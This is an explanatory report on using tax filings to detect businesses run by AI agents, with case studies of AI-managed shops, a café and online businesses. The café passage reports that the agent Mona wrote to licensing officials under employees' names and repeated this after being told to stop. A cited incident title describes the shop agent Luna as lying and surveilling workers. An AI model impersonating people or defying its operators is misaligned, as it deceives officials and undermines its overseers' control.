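# Using Tax Records to Detect Businesses Run by AI Agents

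## What tax authorities record and why AI-run businesses might show up there

Tax authorities hold records on nearly every business that operates openly in their country. A business registers when it starts, reports the wages it pays and its total sales and purchases every month or quarter, and in a growing number of countries submits the details of each invoice. Because the law requires this reporting, the records might also help a government find out whether AI agents have begun to run a meaningful part of the economy, which is otherwise hard to measure. This is a proposal that no revenue authority is known to have adopted, and it relies on records that legislators designed for collecting tax.

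An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps, such as buying, selling or hiring, with little human direction. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a survey chapter for economists, illustrates the ambition for such agents with an instruction from the technologist Mustafa Suleyman: make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months, starting with $100,000. The agent would have to pick products, find suppliers, set prices, pay for advertising and deal with refunds. An AI-run business is one in which agents make most of the operating decisions, whoever owns it. The owner may be a large company or a person who checks the bank balance once a month. An ownerless agent, which earns and spends money but can't be traced to an owner, is a harder case because there may be no business on file.

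An agent can do all this without legal standing of its own. A person forms a company, opens a bank account, signs up with an online marketplace and gives the agent the passwords and a budget. The company is the party to every contract. Several AI-run shops and companies already operate roughly this way.

Agents used to have to borrow a human's card to make payments. In August 2026 the US fintech company Mercury launched cards that give an agent its own payment credential, according to *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards* (2026) from the payments news site PYMNTS. By November Ramp, Corpay and Sunrate were also giving agents corporate cards to pay vendors, book travel and buy supplies, according to PYMNTS's *FinTechs Hand AI Agents the Company Card* (2026). PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026) describes a business account from Ant International, a Singapore-based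 payments group, that agents can use to move money within set permissions. By contrast, JPMorgan Chase blocks agents from shopping with its customers' credit cards, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026). A corporate card or business account belongs to a company, so an agent's spending is recorded in that company's books alongside its staff's spending.

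### The main records

In April 2026, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that compares their tax systems, described tax administrations as among the most data-rich institutions in the public sector. In the 58 jurisdictions that the OECD's *Tax Administration 2025* (2025) covers, tax administrations collect on average 63% of government revenue, and taxpayers file 96% of corporate income tax returns and 99% of value-added tax returns electronically.

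A business's tax record starts with registration, when it gives its name, address, legal form, line of business and usually the people responsible for it. It files again if these details change. The US application for an employer number also includes the number of employees the business expects in the next twelve months. Registration produces the tax number that links all of a taxpayer's later filings, so the OECD's *Registration and identification* (2025) treats registration as the basis for most other tax administration work, including data matching. About three quarters of administrations take part in databases shared by several government bodies, and most of those databases include a business register.

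Employers withhold income tax and social contributions from employees' pay and send the money to the tax authority, with payroll reports that show whom they paid, how much, and how much they withheld. British employers report on or before each payday. American employers generally file a summary every quarter and a statement for each employee once a year. A nonemployer business, which has receipts and is subject to income tax but has no paid employees, files no payroll reports.

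Value-added tax (VAT), which almost every large economy except the United States levies, produces more detailed records. Registered businesses file a return, usually monthly or quarterly, with totals for sales, purchases and the tax on both. Each business charges VAT on its sales and gets a credit for the VAT it paid on its purchases. Suppose the rate is 20% and a sawmill, which for simplicity buys nothing, sells timber to a carpenter for 100 plus 20 of VAT. The sawmill pays that 20 to the tax authority. The carpenter makes a table, sells it to a shop for 250 plus 50 of VAT, subtracts the 20 of VAT paid to the sawmill and pays the authority 30. The shop sells the table to a family for 400 plus 80 of VAT, subtracts the 50 paid to the carpenter and pays the authority another 30. The authority has now collected 80, which is 20% of 400, and the family has borne all of it.

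The carpenter can subtract that 20 only with a valid invoice from the sawmill, so buyers have a reason to insist on proper invoices. The OECD's *Digital Continuous Transactional Reporting for Value Added Tax* (2026) notes that this should, at least in theory, bring every supply into the records. The resulting linked record of sales and purchases is called the VAT chain. It also gives the carpenter's value added, which is sales minus purchases from other businesses, or 150. If the carpenter pays an assistant 90, the payroll ratio, which is payroll divided by value added, is 0.6.

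Many countries collect sales data before a business files its tax return. They require e-invoices, which are invoices in a structured digital format that go to the tax authority at or near the time of sale. An invoice identifies the buyer and seller and lists the goods or services, quantities and prices. Some governments collect the whole document, and others collect only part of the data. According to the OECD's *Compliance management* (2025), in 2023, 46.6% of tax administrations required at least some taxpayers to use e-invoicing, and slightly more than half received data from cash registers or similar devices.

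Businesses file income tax returns once a year. A company reports its revenue, its costs by type (including wages) and its taxable profit, while a sole trader usually reports the business's figures on a personal return. These returns show an ordinary business's spending more fully than any other filing, but they arrive later than most. With a routine extension, an American corporation that uses the calendar year can report its January 2026 earnings as late as October 2027.

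In third-party reporting, an employer, bank, customer or other outsider reports a taxpayer's income or sales on a form called an information return. On the US Form 1099-K, a payment processor or online marketplace reports once a year the payments it handled for a seller each month, along with the seller's name and tax number. The seller does not prepare the form, and there is good evidence that third-party reporting reduces evasion.

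Multinational groups with yearly revenue of roughly €750 million or more must also file a country-by-country report, normally within twelve months of the end of their financial year. The report shows revenue, profit, tax, employees and tangible assets in each country. The parent company's tax authority passes it to tax authorities in other countries, which use it mainly to look for risks in transfer pricing, the prices that companies in one group charge each other. Those prices determine which country gets to tax the group's profit.

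### Legibility

This paperwork increases what the political scientist James C. Scott, in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), called legibility, or how far a state can see and classify what happens in its territory from its own records. His Cato Unbound essay *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010) summarises the argument. Early states knew very little about the people they taxed. Until at least the fourteenth century, most Europeans had no permanent surname, and officials who wanted to find a particular person needed help from the neighbours. Surnames spread roughly as far as the state's administration did. When Florence tried to record its inhabitants' names and wealth in 1427, a third of households in the city declared a second name, compared with a tenth in the countryside.

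Hadfield and Koh draw on the same history to point out that AI agents lack the identity and registration systems that people and firms have. In Scott's terms, this makes agents illegible, even when they work for legible companies.

Two of Scott's warnings apply to tax records. The first is about what he called "tunnel vision". Foresters in eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony counted the timber that would bring the crown revenue and left out nearly everything else in the forest. Tax files are narrow in the same way because they are also kept to raise revenue. The second warning comes from the French tax on doors and windows, which officials chose because counting openings was a quick way to estimate the size of a house. Peasants responded by building houses with fewer openings, and Scott writes in his Cato Unbound essay that the damage to rural health lasted more than a century. Anyone who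 treats a low payroll ratio as a sign of AI should expect similar avoidance. If a low ratio brought unwelcome attention, owners could put a few relatives on the payroll.

### Why the records might work

Tax records are useful mainly because businesses have to file them. A company can't lawfully skip its VAT return, and it faces penalties if the figures are false, whereas it can decline to tell a journalist or a voluntary survey how much its agents do. Tax records also cover nearly the whole formal economy, including small private companies that publish little or nothing.

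Tax authorities can also check these records against each other. They can compare the carpenter's claim for 20 with the sawmill's declared sale, the wages a company deducts on its income tax return with its payroll reports, and a marketplace's information return with the sales a trader declares. Someone who wants to hide a thriving business has to falsify several of these records at once, including some that other people file.

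Suppose the shop that sold the table dismisses its manager and two assistants and has AI agents handle the buying, pricing and customer service. It still sells tables and claims VAT credits on them. Its payroll falls to zero while its value added stays about the same, and it starts receiving invoices from a software supplier. Each change is ordinary by itself, but the combination might stand out, especially if thousands of shops made the same changes within a year or two. A tax authority with monthly data could notice the pattern long before the annual returns came in. This is an inference from how the records work, as no one has shown a tax authority detecting such a case.

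### What the records leave out

These filings establish who owes tax and how much, and none has a standard field for who, or what, made the decisions. The OECD reports that all administrations have procedures to confirm that they are dealing with the taxpayer or an authorised representative, but these procedures are meant to keep out impostors. An agent that logs in with its owner's password and permission appears in the system as the owner.

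The shop's figures also have many ordinary explanations. The owner may have taken over the work herself, hired a contractor or outsourced everything to an agency. Most US businesses have no employees. The payroll ratio can also miss businesses that AI does run. A wholesaler may employ fifty people in its warehouse while agents decide what to stock, from whom and at what price. That business is AI-run by any reasonable definition, but its payroll ratio would look normal.

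Adding a question about AI to tax forms would go against the OECD's advice to collect only the data that a reporting system strictly needs, since each extra item raises businesses' costs. The answers would also be hard to verify. In the same work, the OECD cautions that transaction reporting is only as good as its data, which may be incomplete where activity is informal and false where fraudsters adapt. The data would be incomplete in this way for an ownerless agent that never registered.

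Private companies hold some of the missing information. A fintech company that issues cards to agents knows which cards those are, and a bank that blocks agents at the checkout presumably has some way, however rough, of telling them from people. Ordinary tax filings include none of this, so tax records are probably better suited to showing that an industry is changing than to identifying which businesses in it are AI-run.

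### AI inside the tax office

Tax authorities increasingly use AI themselves, but this is different from detecting businesses run by AI. According to the OECD, the share of administrations using AI rose from 9% in 2016 to 69% in 2023, with another 24% preparing to. The OECD's online overview, *Tax administration*, gives several examples, including Greece's search for undeclared swimming pools in satellite images. Thailand uses language-processing software to sort invoices and find businesses that have not registered. Bloomberg Government's *AI Slashes VAT Non-Compliance Tracking Time, OECD Official Says* (2026) reported that, according to an OECD official speaking in June 2026, some authorities had cut the time they spend tracking VAT non-compliance from nine months to three. In all these cases the AI is used to find unpaid tax or unregistered taxpayers, so it would not detect an AI-run business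 that registers and pays in full.

Officials have also begun to discuss AI in the wider economy. At an OECD forum in January 2026, governments and businesses named AI and crypto among the "emerging challenges" to administering VAT, according to Bloomberg Tax's *OECD Identifies Crypto and AI As Challenges to VAT Systems* (2026). The OECD's tax director spoke about compliance, fraud and adapting to new technology, topics only loosely related to counting AI-run businesses.

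The OECD describes two existing projects that come closer. China's tax administration uses e-invoice data to model macroeconomic trends by industry and region, so invoices can help track the economy as well as administer tax. France's Signaux Faibles ("weak signals") pools tax and social security data from five agencies to produce a quarterly list of companies likely to become insolvent within eighteen months. About 1,000 authorised officials can consult the list, and they contact the companies to offer help. A warning system for AI-run businesses would need a very similar design. But courts record insolvencies and their dates, so the French agencies can compare an old list with what happened. Nobody keeps an equivalent register of businesses run by AI agents, and until someone compiles at least a sample, an authority would struggle to train a similar model or to learn how often it was wrong.

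## Deciding which AI-run businesses the system should detect

Anyone compiling a sample of AI-run businesses must first decide which businesses count, and the businesses' own descriptions don't help much. Swan AI, a software start-up staffed only by its three co-founders, calls itself an "autonomous business" in Indie Hackers' *Building an autonomous business and closing in on $1M ARR*. Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco, advertises itself as "AI-owned", although a start-up run by people pays for it. Listen Labs' *Our intern built the first zero-person business* describes an app whose AI agent needed the company's staff to open its advertising account.

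Outsiders can misjudge autonomy too. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, drew attention in early 2026 because as many as 1.5 million agents were supposedly talking to one another on their own. According to Oreskovic (2026) in Fortune, the security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled them, roughly one for every 88 agents.

A designer can make more progress by asking four separate questions about each business: who makes its decisions, who owns it, who receives the profit and how large it is.

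### Decisions, ownership, profit and size

Decisions are the hardest of these to measure. In an AI-run business, agents make most of the operating decisions, but "most" depends on how one counts them. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in the voice of the shop's AI manager, Luna, says Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, including on prices, orders and staff schedules, most of them without human input. People make fewer but larger decisions. The founders of Andon Labs, the start-up behind the shop, signed its three-year lease, and their team still approves significant purchases, according to Moneywise. Luna runs the shop if every decision counts equally, but that is less clear if decisions are weighted by the money involved.

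Counting the kinds of decision that agents make may work better: what to sell, what to charge, whom to buy from, whom to hire and how to advertise. A business would qualify if, in an ordinary month, agents made most of these decisions without a person approving them first. Some owners already have the records needed for this test. Skyfall AI, a San Francisco start-up whose agents run small online businesses, has software that sorts each proposed action into one of four levels: run it, run it and notify the owner, ask for approval, or block it. For example, an owner might allow refunds of up to $30 automatically and hold larger ones for approval. The software records which rule applied to each decision, so Skyfall could work out what share of decisions went ahead without a person, but tax authorities have no such log.

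Ownership is easier to determine, because it is a legal matter and registers usually record who is responsible for a company. Luna signs Andon Market's home page as "Owner", but that doesn't change who holds the lease or who put up the money. Lawyers have proposed ways a business could operate with no human owner, but neither Andon Labs nor Skyfall has tried one.

Profit normally goes to the owner, but the income may never pass through a bank account in a person's name. Locus, a payments start-up, offers a checkout that settles customers' payments directly into an agent's digital wallet, which is presumably controlled by the person who set it up. Payments to AI suppliers can also absorb most of the revenue before there is any profit. AI companies charge by the token, a small unit of text, and *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported that the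 café's token costs match or exceed its revenue on many days.

A business's size depends on what the authority counts, and tax records are organised by taxpayer. People run Andon Labs, so a system that labelled each taxpayer would correctly label it human-run, and might then miss both the shop and the café inside it. The opposite problem arises with Polsia, a platform on which users supply a business idea and an agent reviews the company every night and decides what to work on. TeamDay's *Polsia* describes one founder's system managing more than 1,000 companies, with the platform earning about $1 million a year. That is about $1,000 per company, but it is Polsia's income, not the companies' sales. Some of these companies may be registered businesses and others little more than a website. A system that counts taxpayers would need a separate way to handle an AI-run shop inside a human-run company,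 perhaps by measuring the shop's sales where the records allow it.

### A scale from AI tools to ownerless agents

Businesses fall on a rough scale according to who makes their decisions and who owns them. At one end are human-run firms that use AI tools, including some with very few people for the money they earn. Fortune (2026) describes a product that was generating nearly $1.5 million in revenue within a month of its launch in February 2025. It also describes Dana Snyder, a consultant with no technical background who used AI coding tools to build a fundraising platform for non-profits in six months. Snyder chose the product and its customers, so hers is a human-run business, even if its payroll is close to zero.

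AI-run businesses whose owners stay involved are further along. These owners set the goals, approve large purchases and step in when something breaks, as Andon Labs and Skyfall do.

Other owners want to do much less. Polsia's users can, in principle, leave the nightly decisions to an agent. Rocketable looks for software products that make $250,000 to $600,000 a year in profit and plans to run them with agents instead of employees. Its founder expects to need a small human team to build the platform this requires, so for now Rocketable is better evidence that investors want agent-run businesses than that agents can run them.

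The most extreme case is an agent with no owner. Luna isn't one, despite what the home page says, because Andon Labs would be liable for the shop's debts and taxes.

A system built on tax records should probably look first for AI-run businesses with human owners, whether those owners are attentive or absent. Both kinds would file the same forms, which don't record how often the owner logs in. Ownerless agents need a separate search, because the most likely sign of one is a missing return. The system should not count human-run firms that use AI tools, but these will be the hardest to exclude because their filings could look much like those of a business run by an agent.

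### Two shops with human staff

Andon Labs is an AI safety start-up that tests agents by giving them real money and businesses to run. It began in Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025 with a small shop run by a Claude model. Anthropic found the model good at locating suppliers but said it passed up many lucrative opportunities. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that, a year later, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson doubted people could do much better at running a vending machine. Petersson added that shops and cafés, with their contractors, staff and regulators, were messier.

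Andon Market opened on 1 April 2026, according to Pirate Wires. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Andon Labs gave Luna, an AI agent, a $100,000 budget, a company card and an internet connection, and asked it to launch a profitable shop. Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the brand, stock, prices and opening hours. It also hired the shop assistants and, according to Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*, found painters on Yelp. By August the shop had made sales but no profit. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which summarises a September press visit, describes the shop as having no customers and losing money fast.

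The first dismissal at the shop shows how hard it can be to say who made a decision. One worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, so Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for the policy and reconsider whether the worker was a good fit. Luna recommended dismissing the worker, and people at the lab reviewed and carried out the recommendation. Payroll records would show only that an employee had left.

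The tax records would also name Andon Labs as the employer of the shop's workers. It formally employs them, with guaranteed pay and full legal protections, so that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. Luna reportedly hired two or three people. The shop's sales would go on California sales tax returns, which have no equivalent of the VAT chain, and a payment processor would report the card takings on a Form 1099-K. If the same company runs the lab and the shop, its income tax return would combine the shop's losses with the lab's much larger research costs. From these records, an official would learn only that an AI start-up had opened an unprofitable gift shop.

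The Stockholm café leaves a longer paper trail because it had to deal with Swedish officials before opening. Cafés in Sweden must register as food businesses before they open and can face sanctions if they don't, according to The Northern Voices' *When Your Boss Is a Bot*. Andon Labs signed the lease and handed it to Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini. Brooks (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *The barista is human* that Mona arranged electricity and internet contracts, secured permits for food handling and outdoor seating, advertised for staff and opened accounts with wholesalers. The café opened on 18 April 2026, according to Business Today (2026).

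Two of Mona's dealings with officials bear on detection. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of how Mona sought an outdoor seating permit. Mona could apply through the police's online service because it did not require BankID, the electronic identity that Swedes use to log in to banks and government websites. The first application included a sketch of a street Mona had never seen, and the police sent it back for revision. According to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, Mona also wrote to the alcohol licensing office under an employee's name, reasoning that officials would answer a person faster. After Andon Labs told it to stop, Mona did it again under a colleague's name. The licensing officials were corresponding with the AI manager, but their files would contain a human name.

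According to the same article, the café took in 44,000 kronor, or about $4,700, in its first two weeks. In two unusual deals, one customer paid $952 for 300 coffees to give away, and a start-up paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. If both payments fell within those two weeks, they made up more than a quarter of the total. By 11 May the café had made a little over $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 left of a budget of about $21,000, according to Brooks. Much of the spending was on one-time setup costs. By November Tuutti was reporting fewer than ten purchases on most days.

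A Swedish VAT return would record the café's small sales and its purchases from bakeries and wholesalers, but it would not explain the odd purchases. Mona ordered 6,000 napkins, bought 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, and placed ten orders with one supplier within 48 hours. Detailed invoices might show that the buyer has a poor memory, which is a real but temporary weakness of some agents. However, an inexperienced human manager can leave a similar record, and a better agent would not leave one. The baristas, like the shop assistants in San Francisco, are employees of Andon Labs. According to Lichtenberg, the café passed an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities, so some Swedish officials have probably heard of Mona, but the tax agency could not learn about it from a VAT return.

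### Businesses that exist only online

Skyfall buys businesses that already have customers. In July 2026 it planned to spend up to $1 million on a small software or e-commerce company and double that company's revenue within six months. *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Skyfall had bought three businesses by November and that a network of agents called Steve-001 was running them, while a human owner set the direction and approved the most important decisions. One business's monthly revenue had increased by 127.7%, another's was still 3% below its level at purchase, and the third business was too new to judge.

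All these figures come from Skyfall, which describes the second business as having "stabilized" after five years of decline. Skyfall says in its release that the first business grew over "the last quarter", but also that Steve had been running it for "over two months", so some of the growth may have come before the agents took over. Skyfall has not given the businesses' names or their revenue in dollars, so a 127.7% rise could mean a few thousand dollars a month or much more. It has set aside another $2 million to buy five start-ups, an average of $400,000 each.

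What tax records show depends on how Skyfall bought the companies. If it bought their shares, each company would keep its tax number and report new owners or responsible people. If it bought only the software and customer lists, the old business would stop reporting sales and Skyfall's reported sales would rise. Neither purchase would add a new AI-run business to a register, so counting new registrations would miss growth by acquisition. That matters if acquisitions like these become common. PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* suggests that investors who buy small companies could use AI to cut the management costs that make such purchases expensive.

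People at Skyfall still handle the tax work. NextView's *Beyond the Next Word*, by one of its investors, describes a plan in which people sign the legal documents, set up the first systems and file the taxes, while the AI handles pricing, growth and operations. A tax official who called with a question would therefore reach a person who could answer it. Payroll would fall if the previous owners had employees who left after the sale, but it would stay at zero if the owner had run the business alone.

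An intern at Listen Labs, which sells software for interviewing consumers, told an agent to create a viral app from scratch using new image models. The agent interviewed 2,000 people over two weeks, tested 100 ideas and launched an app that scored users' looks from a photograph. Most test users disliked it, so the agent turned it into StyleFits, which suggests outfits, haircuts and colours. The agent cut the price from $5 to $3 for eight reports, wrote the advertisements and attracted more than 400 paying users.

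StyleFits earned $1,293 and spent $2,000 on advertising. The agent could not open a Meta advertising account because that required a selfie and an identity document, and it could not enter the live credentials for the payment system. When it needed a person, it wrote a task and a staff member did it. The agent made most of the product decisions, so StyleFits is close to AI-run on that measure, but it is an experiment inside Listen Labs. Unless the company set up a separate entity for it, the $1,293 would be a small part of Listen Labs' revenue.

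### What an official would see

The table lists the evidence each business would probably leave in ordinary tax filings. The entries are inferences from public accounts, since the filings are confidential, and rest on the assumption that the online businesses pay tax in the United States.

| Business | Registration | Payroll | Sales | Purchases | Closest clue to an AI manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
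| Andon Market | Andon Labs or a subsidiary, with a person responsible | Two or three shop workers | State sales tax returns and Form 1099-K | Stock, rent and card spending | Payments to Anthropic, if separate from the lab's other AI costs |
| Andon Café | Andon Labs or a subsidiary, plus food and seating permits | Baristas | VAT returns | Food, supplies and utilities | High AI costs relative to sales |
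| Skyfall's three businesses | Existing companies with a new owner, or Skyfall itself | Possibly none | Form 1099-K and annual income tax returns | Advertising, hosting and software | Skyfall's name as owner |
| StyleFits | Probably Listen Labs | Listen Labs' own staff | $1,293 within the company's total | $2,000 of advertising | Probably none |

No entry would name the AI manager. The closest to direct evidence would be a payment to an AI company, but the café's records may not include one, because Andon Labs may pay for Mona's tokens from a central account that also covers its other experiments. If the café's AI spending were recorded, it would stand out, because few human-run cafés would spend as much on AI as they take in sales. Even then, an invoice for AI services doesn't show whether the model managed the café or wrote its menu.

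Identity checks make the problem worse. Meta's check stopped Listen's agent, so a member of staff stepped in, and the account would then have that person's details on it. The Swedish police service had no such check, so Mona could apply, but the application would still have been on behalf of the café. Whether the check is strict or loose, the record therefore names the human helper or the business rather than the agent. The checks do at least establish who is responsible, which helps keep an AI-run business from becoming an ownerless agent.

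Skyfall's name is a different sort of clue because it depends on press coverage. An official who had read about Steve-001 could look up which companies Skyfall had bought. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents drawn from news reports, names Luna as the shop's manager, and the OECD's *AI-Managed Café in Stockholm Raises Labor and Ethical Concerns* (2026) names Mona as the café's. Both businesses are in the database because Andon Labs wanted people to know about them, but the owner of a profitable AI-run business may prefer to keep quiet.

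The known cases are of limited use for training a detection system because they are mostly demonstrations, with outside money and close attention from their creators. A system trained on them might learn to recognise AI start-ups that lose money selling coffee and candles, rather than AI-run businesses in general.

### Measuring a total without naming businesses

A warning system could estimate how much of a sector AI-run businesses make up, or it could try to list them by name. Estimating their share is considerably easier.

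Suppose that a country has 10,000 gift shops and that AI agents run 100 of them. A test based on tax records flags 80% of the AI-run shops and, by mistake, 5% of the rest. It therefore flags 80 AI-run shops and 495 human-run ones. Only about one in seven of the 575 flagged shops is AI-run, so a flag is a poor guide to who or what runs a particular shop.

An analyst who knows how often the test errs can still estimate how many shops agents run, without knowing which ones. The test would flag 5% of shops if agents ran none of them and 80% if agents ran them all. It actually flags 5.75%, so the estimated share of AI-run shops is (5.75 − 5) ÷ (80 − 5), or 1%, which matches the true share.

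The estimate could be wrong because it depends on the error rate. If the test really flagged 5.75% of human-run shops, a country with no AI-run shops would produce the same 575 flags. Large changes are safer to interpret. If the flagged share later rose to 12.5%, the estimate would be 10% using the original error rate and about 9% using the higher one, so the mistake would matter much less. The analyst would still have to rule out other causes, such as a general move from employees to contractors, which could make more human-run shops look suspicious.

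For an early warning, the sensible first product is a regular estimate of how common AI-run businesses are in each sector. Officials need a list of names only if they intend to contact or investigate particular businesses, and false alarms then become a serious problem. A few confirmed cases would still help measure the test's error rates, provided they were not all experiments already reported in the news.

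### How much activity would be meaningful

Revenue is the most obvious measure of how much of the economy agents run, and the published amounts are tiny. Andon Café's sales up to 11 May and StyleFits' total come to about $7,000. Revenue can mislead as agents begin to trade with each other. If ten AI-run businesses each sell the same $1,000 data set to the next in a circle, they report $10,000 of sales but add no value. Value added, which is revenue minus purchases from other businesses, avoids this double counting. It also makes a wholesaler with large sales and thin margins comparable to a software company.

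Growth matters because the system is meant to give early warning. A single company's growth rate is not very informative, as Skyfall's 127.7% shows, but growth in the AI-run share of a sector could be. If that share doubled every six months, it would go from 1% to 10% in about 20 months. American companies can report January earnings as much as 21 months later, so a system that relied on annual income tax returns might not register the 1% until the share had passed 10%. Monthly or quarterly returns would leave most of those 20 months for a response.

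Agents' share of a sector is probably the best basis for a threshold, because agents will not spread evenly across the economy. Lichtenberg reports Petersson's guess that AI could already run a vending machine company and might need two years for something like Walmart and five for health care. Petersson has a commercial interest in the idea, so the dates deserve some scepticism, but the order is plausible. A national average would hide early concentration in a few sectors. If a sector produces 2% of a country's value added and agents run half of it, they account for only 1% of the national total, even though people working in that sector would consider the change enormous.

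A designer could combine these measures and issue a first alert when AI-run businesses produce an estimated 1% of value added in any sector and that share has at least doubled in a year. The 1% threshold is a convention, and a finance ministry worried about payroll taxes might choose a different figure from an agency worried about losing control of AI systems. If the estimate for a small sector is too noisy to support a 1% threshold, 5% would be more realistic.

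The system would be more useful if it reported separately how much of the activity pays for itself. An AI-run business needs its owner or someone else to fund its growth until it covers its costs, including tokens. Andon Café still depended on funding from Andon Labs, according to figures reported in November.

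## Reading payroll filings and business registrations

An analyst looking for output that grows without workers would start with the payroll ratio, using wages from payroll filings and value added from VAT or income tax returns. The analyst would then spend most of the effort ruling out ordinary reasons for a low or falling ratio.

### The payroll ratio of three firms

Consider three firms that each sell $2 million a year.

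| Firm | Purchases | Value added | Wages | Payroll ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | $0.4 million | $1.6 million | $0.9 million | 0.56 |
| AI-run firm | $0.5 million, including $0.3 million of computing | $1.5 million | None | 0 |
| Property company | $0.5 million | $1.5 million | None | 0 |

The ratio sets the consultancy apart, but it is zero for both the AI-run firm and the property company, which earns its income from rent and has never needed staff. Their computing bills would distinguish them, but only in records that itemise purchases.

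Without those records, the analyst could compare each firm with others in its industry. Zero payroll is normal for a company that owns a few buildings and odd for one that sells $2 million of advice. The analyst could also check earlier years, since the property company's payroll was probably zero long before AI agents existed. The industry comparison depends on accurate industry codes, though, and American filers mostly choose their own, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Nonemployer Statistics Methodology*.

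An industry's average ratio of payroll to value added would be a poor way to detect AI-run firms. If the average is 0.56 and AI-run firms without payroll grow to produce 1% of the industry's value added, the average falls only to about 0.554, and an ordinary pay rise could hide the change. The share of value added from firms with no payroll would change more noticeably, for example from 5% to about 6%.

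Even that share would understate how much work agents do. The consultancy's wages count toward its own value added, but the computing an AI-run firm buys counts toward the supplier's. If the consultancy replaced all its staff with agents that cost $0.6 million a year to run, and sold the same service at the same price, its value added would fall from $1.6 million to $1 million. If such firms made 1% of an industry's sales, they would account for only about 0.6% of its value added. An alert set at 1% of value added would therefore come late, and later still if the agents cost more to run.

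### Ordinary firms that report no wages

The consultancy could also reach a ratio of zero without any AI, most simply by turning its employees into contractors. If it pays them the same $0.9 million, its purchases rise to $1.3 million, its value added falls to $0.7 million and its payroll falls to zero. American businesses report larger payments to individual contractors on an information return, Form 1099-NEC, so the tax authority could add those payments back to both payroll and value added and recover the original ratio of 0.56. But each former employee may now count as a nonemployer business, so a single reorganisation could add ten of them to the national total.

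Many corporate groups keep their staff in one company and their customers in another. If an affiliate employs the consultants and charges $0.9 million for them, the company with the clients has a ratio of zero and the affiliate has a ratio of one. Combining the two companies' figures gives 0.56 again, but only if the analyst knows that they belong to the same group. Andon Labs formally employs the staff in its shop and café, so the same correction would be needed there.

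Employee leasing is harder to correct for. An outside company becomes the legal employer of a client's workers and runs the payroll, so a business that leases all its staff reports no payroll of its own. The U.S. Census Bureau acknowledges that it has no reliable way to identify these businesses and that some end up in its count of nonemployers.

Owner-managers are the most difficult case because they can do the work without drawing wages. Suppose two partners do all the consultancy's work themselves and take the $0.9 million as dividends. Value added stays at $1.6 million and payroll is zero, which is almost exactly the AI-run firm's profile. British owner-managers often pay themselves a small salary and take the rest as dividends because dividends aren't subject to national insurance contributions. Sole traders have no wages to report for themselves because their profit is their pay.

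A rough check is to ask whether the owners could have done the work themselves. If the two partners each work 2,000 hours a year, $1.6 million comes to $400 an hour, which is expensive but possible for consultants. The same figures would be much harder to believe for a restaurant. The check is weakest for work that one skilled person can sell at a high price, such as software, and agents are likely to spread early in that kind of work.

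### How soon payroll filings arrive

The payday reports that British employers file under the Pay As You Earn (PAYE) system are among the quicker sources. From these reports, the tax authority can learn within weeks that a shop has stopped paying its manager. The Office for National Statistics publishes a first estimate of the number of employees about two or three weeks after each month ends, then revises it as late filings arrive.

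In the United States, most employers report their payroll and headcount on Form 941, which is due a month after each quarter ends. If a shop dismisses its staff on 1 July, the return for that quarter is due on 31 October. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) may notice a change sooner, because employers pay over the tax they withhold monthly or more often, but those payments don't include a headcount. Form 941 also has a box for employers filing their last return, whether they have closed or only stopped paying wages. A company that ticks this box and continues to report healthy sales would be an obvious candidate for a closer look.

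Even with prompt payroll data, an analyst can't calculate the ratio until the figures for value added are available. Most British businesses file VAT returns quarterly, so an analyst could calculate it a few months after the work was done. The United States has no VAT, and a business's purchases appear mainly in its annual income tax return. An American analyst could know in the autumn that a shop stopped paying wages in July, but still have to wait a year or more to calculate its value added since then.

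### New registrations

The earliest record of a new American business is usually its application to the IRS for an employer identification number, on Form SS-4. Despite the name, many applicants have no employees and want the number for other purposes, such as opening a bank account. The form asks when the business will first pay wages, and an applicant who gives a date counts as having "planned wages".

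The Census Bureau turns these applications into monthly statistics in less than two weeks. Applications rose from 385,555 in January 2025 to 575,501 in July 2026, according to *Americans Just Filed 500,000 New Business Applications for the 7th Straight Month* (Duprey, 2026). By October they had fallen to 501,609, according to the Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics Press Release*. Only 34,131 of October's applicants planned to pay wages.

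The table compares October with data for two earlier months from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics, February 2026* (2026) and *Business Formation Statistics, June 2026* (2026). All the figures are seasonally adjusted.

| Month in 2026 | All applications | With planned wages | Without planned wages | Share planning wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | 496,443 | 38,235 | 458,208 | 7.7% |
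| June | 531,423 | 35,695 | 495,728 | 6.7% |
| October | 501,609 | 34,131 | 467,478 | 6.8% |

Applications without planned wages rose by 8% between February and June, but by October they were only 2% above February's level. Applications with planned wages fell by 11% from February to October. That decline had started earlier. Axios reports that applications with planned wages had returned to pre-pandemic levels in 2025, while total applications were about 66% above theirs.

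These counts are noisy enough to mislead anyone watching for AI. In February 2026, applications in retail trade fell by 29.7% from the month before, which accounts for more than the entire fall in the national total. AI tools did not get worse that month, but a warning system that counted each rise in registrations as a sign of AI would also have to count this drop, whatever its cause, as a sign of declining AI activity.

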